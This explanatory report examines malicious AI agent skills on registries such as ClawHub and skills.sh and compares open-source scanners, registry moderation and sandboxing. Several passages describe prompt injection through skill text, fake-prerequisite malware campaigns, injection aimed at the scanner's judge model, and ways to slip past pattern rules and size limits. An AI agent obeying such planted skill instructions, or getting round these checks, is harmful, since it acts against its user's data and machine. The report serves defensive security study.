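# Independent scanners of AI agent skills, and how they compare with registry moderation and sandboxing

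## Agent skills and the three points at which a harmful one can be stopped

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out actions for a user, such as running a command or sending a message. An agent skill is an add-on consisting of a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began supporting skills in October 2025. Skills also work in OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine.

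Users mostly get skills from strangers, through public catalogues called registries, and some of those strangers mean harm. Three kinds of control can protect users. The people who run a registry can refuse or remove a harmful skill. A scanner, a program that inspects a skill's files, can warn about it. A sandbox, an enforced limit on what an agent's actions can reach, can contain the damage. Scanners are appealing because anyone can run one without the consent of the registry or the agent's maker. Whether a scanner can replace the other two controls, or only add to them, depends largely on the information available to each when it acts.

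### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with metadata, where the author must name the skill and describe what it does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on format. Authors may add scripts, reference documents and templates. They may also use an experimental field, allowed-tools, to list tools that count as approved in advance, though support for it varies from agent to agent.

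An agent loads a skill in three steps. At startup it reads the name and description of every installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic places these lines in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request. When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the whole of SKILL.md. It opens the other files or runs the scripts only if the task requires them. Loading in steps saves space in the model's limited working memory, but it also puts a stranger's description in front of the model in every session, even when the skill isn't used.

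An agent following a skill acts with the user's own permissions, so the skill can run shell commands (typed orders to the operating system), use the network and change files (Seddik, 2026, *Skill Constellations*). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, contrast this with the Model Context Protocol, an older way of connecting agents to tools, in which the code runs on a separately administered server. An attacker who publishes a skill does not need to break in, because the user has already given the agent access.

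A skill's written instructions matter as much as its code, and most skills have no code. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found scripts in 44.1% of the skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, and in no more than 15.7% of those from any of the three other sources they crawled. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) searched the text of 64,324 readable ClawHub skills from June 2026 and found that 58.08% matched their patterns for running shell commands and 57.06% matched those for network access. The patterns are loose (a web address can count as network access), and a match does not show that anything ran. But an agent can turn written instructions into commands, so a skill without scripts can still do what a program does.

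Attackers use both routes. Liu and colleagues show a skill named math-calculator whose Python script contained a reverse shell, a hidden connection that gives an outsider control of the machine. Antivirus engineers have known this kind of code attack for decades. The more common attack on ClawHub needs only text. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test set for scanners, includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 607 of them (86.3%) require the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting a harmless-looking task. The ClawHavoc campaign of early 2026 worked this way. The skill's folder can look clean because the malware is stored on another server and downloaded only when someone follows the installation step.

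Prompt injection is the general term for attacks through text. An attacker puts words where a model will read them, and the model follows them as instructions instead of doing what its user wanted. The text usually comes from a web page or an email, which the agent should treat only as information. A skill is a harder case because users install it so that the agent will follow its text. Liu and colleagues looked for sentences that override the user's instructions, directives in HTML comments or invisible characters, and phrasing that nudges the agent towards unsafe actions. A program can search for the traces that crude overrides leave, but a politely worded harmful instruction looks much like a legitimate one.

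### Malicious, careless and over-privileged skills

A malicious skill is one that its author built to do harm. Liu and colleagues count a skill as malicious if it behaves harmfully, such as by stealing credentials or sending private data to an outside server, and its implementation shows signs that the author intended the harm. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They ran the suspicious ones in isolated containers baited with fake passwords, reviewed the results by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630 of the skills collected.

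A vulnerable skill is the result of carelessness rather than malice. Its author may have left a working password in a file or written a script that passes unchecked input to the shell, and may well be the first person harmed. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working credentials among the 238,180 skills they analysed, including keys to NVIDIA's API and to MongoDB databases.

Over-privileged skills take more access than the job needs, and under-disclosed skills do things their descriptions omit. A skill that deletes old backups, for example, is doing its job if its description mentions deletion but is a hazard if not. *SkillScope* (2026) ties over-privilege to the task, so an action that suits one request can be excessive for another. On disclosure, *SkillPrivus* (2026) compares skills' descriptions with their files, and it treats the handling of personal data as a separate problem, whether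 or not the skill is malicious or over-scoped.

Reported counts depend heavily on which of these an author means. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, released a snapshot of 67,453 ClawHub skills from 31 May 2026 with the registry's own verdicts. The registry's automated review had labelled 206 of them malicious, or 0.3%, and 25,504 suspicious, or 38%. A language model produced almost all of those labels, and Koc and colleagues do not present them as ground truth. Even so, the proportions indicate that most of what worries a reviewer is excess authority or poor disclosure. Koc and colleagues argue that trust in a skill depends on how well its stated purpose, the authority it requests and the setting in which it runs fit together, which a reviewer cannot determine from the code alone.

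### From publication to execution

ClawHub is a hosting registry, meaning it stores the skills themselves. A publisher uploads a folder, and OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* describes each release as a permanent version record that later uploads do not overwrite. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the only requirement for publishing was a GitHub account at least a week old. ClawHub has since added an automated review before a skill enters the catalogue. A user installs a listed skill with a command that fetches the files from ClawHub and records their source, so that updates come from the same place. Because ClawHub holds the files, its moderators can remove a release from search and block its installation at the same time, but they cannot undo what an agent has already done with it.

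The second main registry, skills.sh, is an indexing registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. Its entries point to GitHub repositories that other people control, so developers don't upload skills to it. A user installs a skill directly from its repository by typing "npx skills add" and the repository's name. According to *From Registry to Repository* (2026), skills.sh registers only skills that developers have added with that command. A skill can therefore be installed before it is listed, and so before any registry review.

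Vercel does act after a skill is listed. Three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, audit the listed skills, and Vercel promises in *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* to hide malicious ones from search and show audit results before installation. Vercel's *About skills.sh* says that skills that fail every partner's audit are removed from the directory, but it also advises users to read a skill's SKILL.md before installing it. Removal leaves the files on GitHub, and the files of a skill that is still listed can change or disappear. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 skills in the marketplaces' indexes that no longer existed at the listed location. They also found seven abandoned repositories, containing 121 skills, that an attacker could have taken over to serve new content under an old listing. One of those skills had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

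A scanner needs only the skill's files, so it can be used at more points than the other two controls. An author can run one before publishing, a registry at upload, and a user before installing or again after an update. Scanners are weakest at detecting what happens once the skill is running. Koc and colleagues distinguish the artifact layer (the files), the tool layer (the outside services the skill expects to use) and the runtime layer (what the agent actually does), and they note that none of the three scanners behind ClawHub's verdicts fully observes the runtime layer. If a skill fetches a script from another server, whoever controls that server can change the script after the scan.

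The sandbox acts only at execution, after the skill has passed every earlier control. It limits which files, network addresses, credentials and programs the agent can touch, whichever skill is running, so it does not have to judge whether the skill is bad. Xiong and Zhang make the related point that identical skill text can carry different powers on different machines, because the host's settings decide what the agent may do. Tight limits also make the agent less useful. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* calls tight confinement the only real countermeasure to such attacks, but also the opposite of what OpenClaw is for.

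Many skills bypass registry moderation because developers copy them directly from one GitHub repository to another, which leaves only the scanner and the sandbox to stop a harmful one. Seddik traced 2,193,119 cases of a repository acquiring a skill and found that only 20.9% of copies follow a later edit of their source. If the original author fixes a dangerous line, most copies still contain it.

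### How large the registries are

Published sizes vary with the date and the counting rule. The latest figure for skills.sh comes from Vercel's 5 June 2026 announcement, *The skills.sh API is now available*.

| Registry | Date in 2026 | Skills | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 9 March | 18,412 | Skills on offer | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| ClawHub | 20 March | 33,399 | Listings, reconstructed later | Xiong and Zhang |
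| ClawHub | 31 May | 67,453 | Latest public versions with a verdict | Koc and colleagues |
| ClawHub | 22 June | 65,175 | Public listings | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 14 July | 68,096 | Public listings | Xiong and Zhang |
| skills.sh | 9 March | 86,800 | Skills on offer | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| skills.sh | 5 June | Over 600,000 | Skills open to search through the API | Vercel |

Only Xiong and Zhang's three figures come close to forming a time series. By their count, ClawHub grew by 95% in the 91 days to 22 June and by about 4% in the next three weeks, so the rapid growth was largely over by summer. The jump from 18,412 to 33,399 within eleven days in March probably reflects both real growth and a difference in counting method. Of the listings visible in June, 26,229 dated from March, an average pace that would add about 9,300 skills in eleven days, well short of the 15,000 recorded.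 The sevenfold rise at skills.sh may also partly reflect a difference in what was counted, since Vercel describes the 600,000 as coming "from across the open-source ecosystem", which may be a wider set than the directory that Holzbauer and colleagues crawled.

Both registries are small compared with GitHub. The dataset *GitSkills* (2026) contains 1,877,981 distinct SKILL.md texts. Findings about ClawHub therefore cover only a small part of the available skills, and perhaps an unusual part, given how many more of its skills contain scripts.

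### Open-source, independent and community-run scanners

"Open-source", "independent" and "community-run" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A scanner is open-source if its licence lets anyone read, run and modify the code. It is independent if its maintainers do not operate the registry or agent platform concerned. It is community-run if outside contributors, rather than a single company, control its rules and releases.

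The best-known open-source scanners are Cisco's Skill Scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Snyk's Agent Scan. Their open licences let anyone copy them and change the rules in the copy, but each company decides what goes into its own releases. Publishing the code also doesn't make a check independent. Vercel publishes the code of skills.sh, and ClawHub's code is under the permissive MIT licence, but a check that either operator runs on its own registry is still an internal one.

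Scanners also differ in how independent they are. Snyk counts as independent because it does not operate skills.sh, but it supplies audits to the site as Vercel's partner. NVIDIA does not operate ClawHub, but ClawHub uses SkillSpector's findings in its verdicts, and staff of NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation wrote *ClawHub Security Signals* together. These ties do not make the results wrong, but a SkillSpector result is not a second opinion on a ClawHub skill, because the registry has already used it.

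### How to measure a scanner's errors

A scanner flags a skill when it reports the skill as suspicious or malicious, and a flag can be mistaken. Three measures describe how often this happens. Suppose 10 of 1,000 skills are bad, and a scanner flags 8 of them along with 50 of the 990 acceptable skills.

- Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of bad skills that the scanner flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
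- Specificity is the share of acceptable skills that it leaves alone: 940 of 990, or 95%.
- Precision is the share of flagged skills that are bad: 8 of 58, or 14%.

Precision is the measure users notice, and it depends on how common bad skills are. If 100 of the 1,000 skills were bad, the same scanner would flag 80 of them and about 45 acceptable ones, and its precision would rise to 64% without any change to its rules. A vendor can therefore report high precision on a test set that is half malware, even if most of the warnings its customers see on a real registry are false.

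Sensitivity is the hardest to establish, because someone has to find the bad skills that the scanner missed. The search patterns that Liu and colleagues used flagged 4,287 skills, of which 157 proved malicious, a precision of 3.7%. The researchers did not run the other 94,093 skills, so the patterns' sensitivity is unknown. Measured sensitivity also depends on what counts as "bad". The human reviewers in Xiong and Zhang's study marked any skill with a definite concern that warranted human review. This category is much broader than malicious skills, so a scanner built to catch malware will look insensitive when measured against it.

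Small tests also cannot rule out large errors. Snyk claims 90–100% recall on confirmed malicious skills for its most severe class of alerts, and no false alarms on the 100 most popular legitimate skills from skills.sh. Those 100 are not a random sample, but even if they were, finding no false alarms would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Across 600,000 skills, a 3% rate would mean 18,000 wrongly flagged.

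## How an open-source skill scanner works

Most skill scanners follow the same steps, each prone to its own kinds of error. The scanner collects a skill's files, searches them for known patterns and traces how data moves through any code. It may then ask a language model whether the contents fit the skill's stated purpose. Finally, it combines the findings into a score or a pass/fail result. None of these steps runs the skill. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, the manual for the company's scanner as of July 2026, also warns that the tool does nothing to contain a skill that the user installs anyway.

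### Collecting the files

SkillSpector accepts a folder, a single file, a zip archive or a Git repository URL, and lists the files inside with their types and lengths. Every later step misses anything not on that list, including the malware that the ClawHavoc campaign kept on other servers.

Size limits create another gap. The small project *skill-scanner*, published by the individual GitHub account thedevappsecguy, is unrelated to Cisco's similarly named tool. It sends at most 400,000 characters to its language model and skips files beyond that. It notes the omission beside the result, but an attacker could still use filler to push a harmful file past the limit.

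Compiled files are harder to inspect. Python can save a compiled copy of a script, known as bytecode, and run that copy instead of the readable source, so an author could ship harmless source alongside harmful bytecode. Cisco's scanner checks the integrity of bytecode, according to the company's *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved*. In August, NVIDIA took the blunter approach of reporting a high-severity finding for any skill that ships bytecode at all, according to its release notes, *SkillSpector v2.9.4* (2026).

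Collecting a skill's files can also expose the private documents of the person running the scan. A skill may contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, and a scanner that follows the link could read files outside the skill's folder. SkillSpector 2.9.4 rejects such links.

### Matching known patterns

The scanner next compares the text of every file with a list of rules. The simplest rules are regular expressions, which are patterns that describe text. One SkillSpector rule matches commands that download a script and run it immediately, as "curl | bash" does. Other rules use YARA, a language from malware research that lets an analyst combine strings and conditions under one name, for instance to recognise a cryptocurrency miner. Each match produces a finding with a rule name, a severity, a file and a line number.

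Pattern matching is fast and uses little compute, and the same version gives the same answer each time. However, it matches text without interpreting what the text means. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.5.3* (2026) fixed a rule that treated JavaScript's RegExp.exec as unsafe. That function only searches text, but it shares the name "exec" with functions that run code in other languages.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness by writing a dangerous call in an unfamiliar way. Python programmers normally run a shell command with os.system, but they can also look up the function "system" by name while the program runs. Two of SkillSpector's older rules miss this second method, and NVIDIA added a rule for it between May and July. Because the rules are public, an attacker can test a skill against them before publishing it. NVIDIA acknowledges that SkillSpector may miss patterns in languages other than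 English and cannot read text inside images.

For one check at this stage, SkillSpector sends the names and versions of the software packages a skill depends on to OSV.dev, a public database of known vulnerabilities. If the database is unreachable, the scanner uses a short built-in list instead, so an offline scan may miss a vulnerable package that an online scan would report.

### Following data through the code

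A pattern rule can detect that a script reads a password and contacts a server, but not whether it sends the password to the server. Data-flow analysis checks for this. The scanner parses the code into an abstract syntax tree, a structured map of its operations, and marks values from sensitive places, such as a password file, as tainted. It then follows those values between variables and reports any that reach a risky destination, such as a network request.

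SkillSpector has five rules of this kind. The most severe cover credentials sent over the network and outside input passed to a function that can run code. Its syntax-tree analysis handles only Python. Cisco's data-flow analyser also works on Python, and a separate Cisco check follows shell pipelines, in which one command passes its output to the next. A password-stealing script in JavaScript therefore faces weaker checks than the same script in Python.

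Data-flow analysis also fails when the agent connects the steps. Suppose SKILL.md contains instructions to read a configuration file and later include "the current settings" in a support request. The agent carries the data from the file to the network by following these instructions, so the scanner has no code to trace. It depends instead on a pattern rule that matches the wording or a model that can interpret the request.

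### The language model as judge

In the model-based step, the scanner gives a language model the skill's instructions and scripts, and the model returns findings with explanations. A model can compare a skill's description with what the skill does, which is difficult to express as a pattern. OpenClaw displays one such finding about a skill advertised as a mandatory, local security gate. SkillSpector reported that the skill uploaded the content it scanned, updated itself from a remote source and did not enforce its own blocks. SkillSpector gave the finding a confidence of 97%, which is its own rating and not a tested probability.

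SkillSpector also uses the model to discard false alarms from the earlier steps. NVIDIA reports a precision of about 87% after this filtering but doesn't describe the test it used.

SkillSpector uses DeepSeek V4 Flash through NVIDIA's service by default, but a user can switch to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a small Llama model running on a home computer. Two people using different models can run the same version of SkillSpector on the same skill and get different findings. A report that SkillSpector found nothing is hard to interpret without knowing which version and model were used.

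The judge is also exposed to prompt injection, because it has to read the attacker's text to assess it. A skill might include a paragraph telling any reviewing model that a security team has already approved the skill. NVIDIA warns the judge about such manipulation in its prompt. When SkillSpector uses Claude's or Codex's command-line program as the judge, it also disables the program's tools. A successful injection might then distort the finding but should not be able to run a command.

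Sometimes the scanner cannot parse the model's answer. According to NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.9.3*, if repeated attempts fail, the affected part of the skill remains unanalysed, and the scanner now marks the analysis as incomplete. Treating the missing answer as "no findings" would falsely reassure the user.

### Turning findings into a decision

By this point a scanner may have several findings about the same line of code, some of them wrong. Cisco offers an optional meta-analyser that reviews the combined findings to filter out false alarms and set priorities. The small skill-scanner project simply takes the more severe of two ratings, one from its language model and one from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, so a single false alarm can decide the result. Filtering reduces that risk, but it can also remove a correct warning.

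SkillSpector converts its remaining findings into a score from 0 to 100. A critical finding adds 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5, and executable scripts multiply the score by 1.3. Scores up to 20 mean "safe", scores from 21 to 50 mean "caution", and anything higher means "do not install". An automated installer that relies only on the scanner's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, will accept skills rated either "safe" or "caution".

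Under these weights, two high findings give 65 points in a skill with scripts, enough for "do not install", but only 50 in a text-only skill. A single critical finding in a text-only skill also gives 50, so it passes the exit-code test, while six medium findings give 60 and fail it. The lower scores for text matter because the most common attack on ClawHub needs only written instructions. Version 2.9.4 sets a minimum score for high-impact findings, which may close part of this gap, but its release notes do not give the minimum.

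SkillSpector also lets users record accepted findings in a baseline file, and later scans leave those findings out of the score. This saves a team from repeatedly reviewing the same harmless warning. But a baseline can exclude a whole rule or file path, which could hide a new problem after an update.

### The Cisco, NVIDIA and Snyk scanners

| Scanner | Default scan | What leaves the user's machine | Result |
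|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Three core analysers that need no outside account | Skill contents, if the user turns on the language model or Cisco's cloud service | Findings by severity, with an adjustable failure threshold |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | 11 static analysers and a language model | File contents to the model provider, and package names to OSV.dev | Score from 0 to 100, failing above 50 |
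| Snyk Agent Scan | Checks on both code and instructions | The skill itself, when the user uploads it to the web version | Critical, high and medium findings |

The defaults differ most between Cisco and NVIDIA. Cisco makes users opt in to Python data-flow analysis, the language model, VirusTotal and its own AI Defense cloud service. A basic Cisco scan therefore keeps skill contents private, but it omits the checks best suited to detecting subtle instructions. NVIDIA uses the language model by default, so users must turn it off or run a local model to keep file contents on their machine. Even then, the scanner sends package names to OSV.dev.

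Users can easily overlook the privacy risk when a skill runs the scanner for them. ClawHub's *Cisco AI Skill Scanner*, a review of one such skill, advises people to use the language-model option only on content they have approved for external processing.

NVIDIA publishes the clearest rule count for its scanner, SkillSpector, which is released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. SkillSpector had 64 patterns in 16 categories in May and 68 in 17 categories by July. Three of the four new patterns target text that tells an agent never to refuse, to omit warnings or to ignore its safety rules. The count is a poor measure of coverage, since one pattern may catch a whole family of attacks and another only a single function name.

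Cisco places more emphasis on customisation, and its *Skill Scanner* documentation offers preset scan policies and a guide to writing new signature, YARA and Python rules. A bank could, for example, set its own copy to report every outside network address as a serious finding. The comparison *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners* repeats Cisco's caution that a scan without findings shows only that the tool detected no known threat pattern.

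Snyk's list of risks extends well beyond malware to include hardcoded passwords, direct access to financial systems and exposure to third-party content (Huszcza, 2026, *Introducing Agent Scan*). Snyk analysed 3,984 skills and found at least one security issue in 36.8% of them, or roughly 1,470, but confirmed 76 as malicious. Most of its findings therefore concern weaknesses or dangerous capabilities in skills that nobody has shown to be malicious.

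### Who maintains the scanners

Outsiders can propose changes to SkillSpector. For version 2.9.4, NVIDIA imported six public changes and tested them on its internal development server. In May, NVIDIA pointed developers to instructions for producing a public branch from the repository, which suggests that the public code came from an internal project. The project is active, with 244 recorded changes by July and two releases eight days apart in August (2.5.3 and 2.9.4). These figures do not measure how many of the rules came from outside the company.

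Cisco's scanner is likewise a company project: Cisco credits its AI Defense team with building the tools "for the AI security community".

Smaller projects are independent of these companies, but most depend on one person or on another scanner. The skill-scanner project invites contributions, but its releases come from one person's account. It also has few detection rules for outsiders to improve, because it relies on a language model and VirusTotal. As of version 0.3.2, stronger prompts and realistic malicious test skills were still on its list of planned work. Another project, *skillfn*, had only six recorded changes. It requires SkillSpector for its security check, so someone who runs both tools is running the same scanner twice.

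skills.cat's *skill security audit* describes a more self-contained tool, with 13 detectors and a replaceable database of known warning signs. One detector looks for long strings in Base64, an encoding that can disguise commands, and another for code that downloads and executes a file. Other projects are much thinner. ClawHub's *Skill Security Scanner* reviews a skill of that name that has no code of its own, only written instructions for three checks, and notes that its README overstates what they cover.

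Several of these small scanners are themselves skills, so users must trust them with an agent's permissions. ClawHub's *SkillScan* warns that the SkillScan skill uploads the skills it examines to an outside server and can silently replace its own code. Skills.sh's *claw-skill-guard* (2026) reports that Snyk's scanner gave another security skill its highest risk rating. One finding was that the skill downloads untrusted skills from the internet, which a scanner of public skills almost has to do.

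None of these projects appears to be community-run, with outsiders controlling its rules and releases. If NVIDIA abandoned SkillSpector, the open licence would let other people copy the code and continue it, but they would need enough maintainers to investigate new attacks, correct false alarms and decide which rules to accept.

### A worked case: the Granola skill

The ClawHub skill scald/granola copies a user's notes from Granola, a meeting-transcription app, into local files. Koc and colleagues use it to show how two checks can seem to contradict each other. SkillSpector gave the skill 100, the worst possible score, while ClawHub's final verdict in the 31 May snapshot was clean.

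According to an earlier review, ClawHub's *Granola Meeting Transcripts* (2026), the skill's Python script opens a file belonging to the Granola app, takes the login token that keeps the user signed in, and uses it to request meeting records from Granola's server. The table matches this behaviour to NVIDIA's published rules to show one plausible way the skill could have scored 100, but the actual scan may have triggered different rules.

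| What the skill does | Step that can detect it | Matching SkillSpector rule | Points | ClawHub's assessment, 10 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the user's login token | Pattern rules | Credential Access | 25 | Disclosed and fits the purpose |
| Sends the token to Granola's server | Data-flow analysis | File Read to Network Exfiltration | 25 | Disclosed and fits the purpose |
| Contacts an outside address | Pattern rules | External Transmission | 10 | No separate finding |
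| Offers to repeat the sync every six hours | Pattern rules | Session Persistence | 25 | Disclosed, and the user must enable it |
| Asks for a software package without fixing its version | Pattern rules | Unpinned Dependencies | 5 | Common and relevant to the task |
| Saves meeting records to disk | Language model at most | No specific rule | 0 | Expected, but the records may be sensitive |

The points add up to 90, and the multiplier for scripts raises the total to 117, above the scale's maximum of 100. All of these behaviours are real, and a program that steals meeting notes would also read the token, contact a server and perhaps schedule itself to run again.

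This skill differs from one that steals data in where the data goes and what the user knows. VirusTotal's assessment of 13 May, which ClawHub displays, found that the script connects only to Granola's own server, with no evidence that it sends data to an unauthorised one. The skill's documentation discloses that it uses the token. ClawHub's reviewer considers that context, whereas a point total mainly reflects how many risky features are present.

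Both results can therefore be right. The score of 100 reflects how much access the user is granting, and the clean verdict reflects a judgement that the skill uses that access for its stated purpose. Koc and colleagues interpret the results this way and say that SkillSpector's findings should not block an installation by themselves. That reading is harder to reconcile with NVIDIA's manual, in which NVIDIA labels any score above 50 "do not install" and suggests that installers block those skills. Doing so would stop a user from installing a tool that does exactly what it promises.

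ClawHub had labelled the same skill "Review" on 10 May, before the clean verdict. Even then, the reviewer considered the skill's behaviour disclosed and appropriate, so the dispute was mostly about how much sensitive access a skill can have before a person should look at it.

Neither result shows whether the meeting notes are safe for an agent to read, because inspecting a skill's files cannot reveal what later transcripts will contain. A participant could dictate or paste an instruction that ends up in a transcript, and an agent that later searches the saved files might follow it. According to skills.sh's *granola* (2026), Snyk's scanner raised this concern about a different Granola skill and rated the risk medium.

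### Running the skill to see what it does

Dynamic analysis runs the skill in an isolated environment and records the files it opens, the servers it contacts and the actions the agent takes. It can catch malware downloaded from another server during installation, which file inspection misses. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate signal of risk, but they say it is difficult to apply across a registry and needs a lot of resources, which they don't quantify.

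When Liu and colleagues looked for malicious skills, their search patterns cut the collection to 4.4% of its size. They still had to test about 27 skills for each one they confirmed as malicious, and manual review added to the work.

Testing every skill by running it would take far more computation. Assuming five minutes per run for illustration, one machine would need about 234 days to test all 67,453 skills in the ClawHub snapshot once. Many machines could share the work, but each run would also need an agent and a model to follow the skill's instructions. The agent might choose different actions on another run, and an attacker could write a skill that does nothing harmful until a certain date or until a particular file is present.

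A realistic test also needs the environment the script expects. The Granola script looks for its token in a macOS folder. In an ordinary Linux container without the Granola app, it would find no token and have nothing to send. To see how the script handles a user's credentials, a tester would have to plant a fake token and imitate Granola's server.

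## How accurate the scanners are, and why they disagree

Because running every skill takes so many resources, researchers have mostly judged scanners by comparing them with one another, with a registry's verdicts, with human reviewers' opinions, and with collections of harmful skills. These standards measure different things, so a scanner can do well on one and badly on another.

### How often scanners flag the same skills

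Koc and colleagues made the largest comparison. Their May snapshot of 67,453 ClawHub skills includes results from VirusTotal, SkillSpector, and a static analysis of each skill's files. At least one of the three flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8%. For 29,153 of those (81.9%), only one scanner raised a flag. All three flagged the same 468 skills, or 0.69% of the snapshot.

Much of the disagreement comes from how readily each tool flags skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and static analysis 6.6%. SkillSpector accounts for 91% of the flags raised by only one scanner. A high share was almost inevitable, because VirusTotal and static analysis together flagged only about 9,000 skills. SkillSpector also flagged most of the skills that the other two did, 79% for static analysis and 63% for VirusTotal.

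A tool that flags half of everything will agree with any other tool fairly often by chance. Koc and colleagues corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The pair that agreed most, static analysis and SkillSpector, reached 0.082, so the scanners' flags are only weakly related.

Holzbauer and colleagues found the same pattern on skills.sh in early 2026. They compared the site's three audit partners with Cisco's scanner and with their own analysis, which used the language model GPT-5.3. Of the 27,111 skills that all five tools examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one tool, 6,032 by exactly one, and 33 by all five.

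Scanners flagged from 3.8% of skills (Socket on skills.sh) to 41.9% (OpenClaw's own scanner on ClawHub). Part of that gap reflects the different skills on each site, but the choice of scanner seems to matter more. Cisco's scanner flagged similar shares on both sites, 16.7% on ClawHub and 14.0% on skills.sh, while the rates for different scanners on skills.sh ranged from 3.8% to 27.3% (the GPT-5.3 analysis).

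A scanner's flag rate can also change within months, so a figure can mislead readers who don't know its date. Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned, but the rate was down to 7.7% in the May snapshot. New skills, changes at VirusTotal or a different treatment of uncertain results could each explain some of the fall.

### The reversal between suspicious and malicious skills

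Koc and colleagues also compared each scanner's flags with ClawHub's final verdicts. SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious skills and hardly any of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal did the opposite.

| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
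| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

They attribute the disagreement to differences in what the tools look for. Antivirus engines recognise malware in a skill's bundled files, whereas SkillSpector looks for excess authority and poor disclosure in its instructions. For example, a skill for controlling Roku televisions, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, does its job but also accepts commands through Telegram, a messaging app, without properly disclosing this or clearly limiting who can send them. This kind of problem leads to a suspicious verdict, but it isn't malware, so an antivirus engine would not be expected to flag it.

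Some skills are judged malicious for reasons other than malware. ClawHub gave that verdict to a browser-automation skill that openly promotes ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. The skill may do what the person installing it wants, but it harms the websites it is used on. Of the 206 skills judged malicious, 50 had not been flagged by any scanner. ClawHub's reviewing model based those verdicts on the publisher, the skill's origin and its moderation history.

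These percentages do not measure accuracy, because ClawHub's reviewing model receives the scanners' results before it produces a verdict. If the model gives heavy weight to VirusTotal detections, VirusTotal will appear good at finding malicious skills whether or not its detections are correct. Koc and colleagues raise a similar concern about SkillSpector, since both it and the reviewer rely on language models and may share biases.

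SkillSpector's 6.8% is also strangely low. A tool that could not recognise malware should flag malicious and clean skills at about the same rate, but SkillSpector flagged 32.7% of the clean ones. Missing results may be part of the reason. Koc and colleagues counted a skill as unflagged when its scan failed or never finished, and 1,247 skills in the snapshot had no usable SkillSpector result. If many of the 206 malicious skills were among them, that would partly explain why SkillSpector flagged malicious skills less often than clean ones.

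### What human reviewers would have flagged

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement, which avoids the circularity. They started with 61,990 listings from June 2026 that had results from an LLM-based scanner, static analysis and VirusTotal. They kept only skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from 20 March, so that reviewers would see the same files as the scanners. That left 276 skills, 122 with at least one flag and 154 with none.

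Xiong and Zhang drew 180 skills from this pool, and two reviewers with software-security experience labelled each one without seeing the scanner results. The reviewers discussed their disagreements and settled on 69 skills to flag and 111 to leave alone. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent all 276 skills.

The reviewers considered risks to privacy, money or data integrity as well as malice. They did not count access to something sensitive against a skill if it disclosed the access and had adequate safeguards.

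| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-based scanner | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

The LLM-based scanner found far more of the skills that worried the reviewers than static analysis did, but it also raised more false alarms. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 53% to 70%. VirusTotal, which looks for malware, missed most of these broader concerns.

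A clean result from all three scanners was weak reassurance. The reviewers would have flagged 24.16% of the weighted cases that no scanner had flagged, or about 37 of the 154, though those 37 were not necessarily malware.

The published rates imply that the reviewers would flag about 107 of the 276 skills, or 39%. ClawHub rated 38% of skills suspicious in May, so its reviewing model may flag skills no more often than a human would, although the two groups of skills differ. The 276 skills had not changed since March, so they are not a random sample of ClawHub, and newer or frequently updated skills might give different results.

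### What the surrounding repository can explain

A skill's files can look alarming because the scanner has no information about the project they belong to. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) gives a common example from a library of skills for researchers. The library's maintainers published a scan from 27 July with 988 findings. Several rules repeatedly flagged skills for reading their own API key (a password for an online service) and using it to contact that same service. The maintainers call this a systematic false alarm, but they also found and fixed one real problem under a similar rule.

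Liu and colleagues traced many of the false alarms from Cisco's scanner to similar causes. It flagged fake passwords in test files as leaks and a routine command for clearing temporary files as destructive. A person who knew what the files were for would quickly dismiss both findings.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether this kind of context could clear skills in bulk. They randomly chose 3,000 pairings of a skill with a GitHub repository, using only skills that both Cisco's scanner and their GPT-5.3 analysis rated high-risk, and managed to copy 2,887. A language model then checked whether each skill fitted its repository's documentation and code, and whether the repository looked malicious. Only 15 of the 2,887 pairings (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

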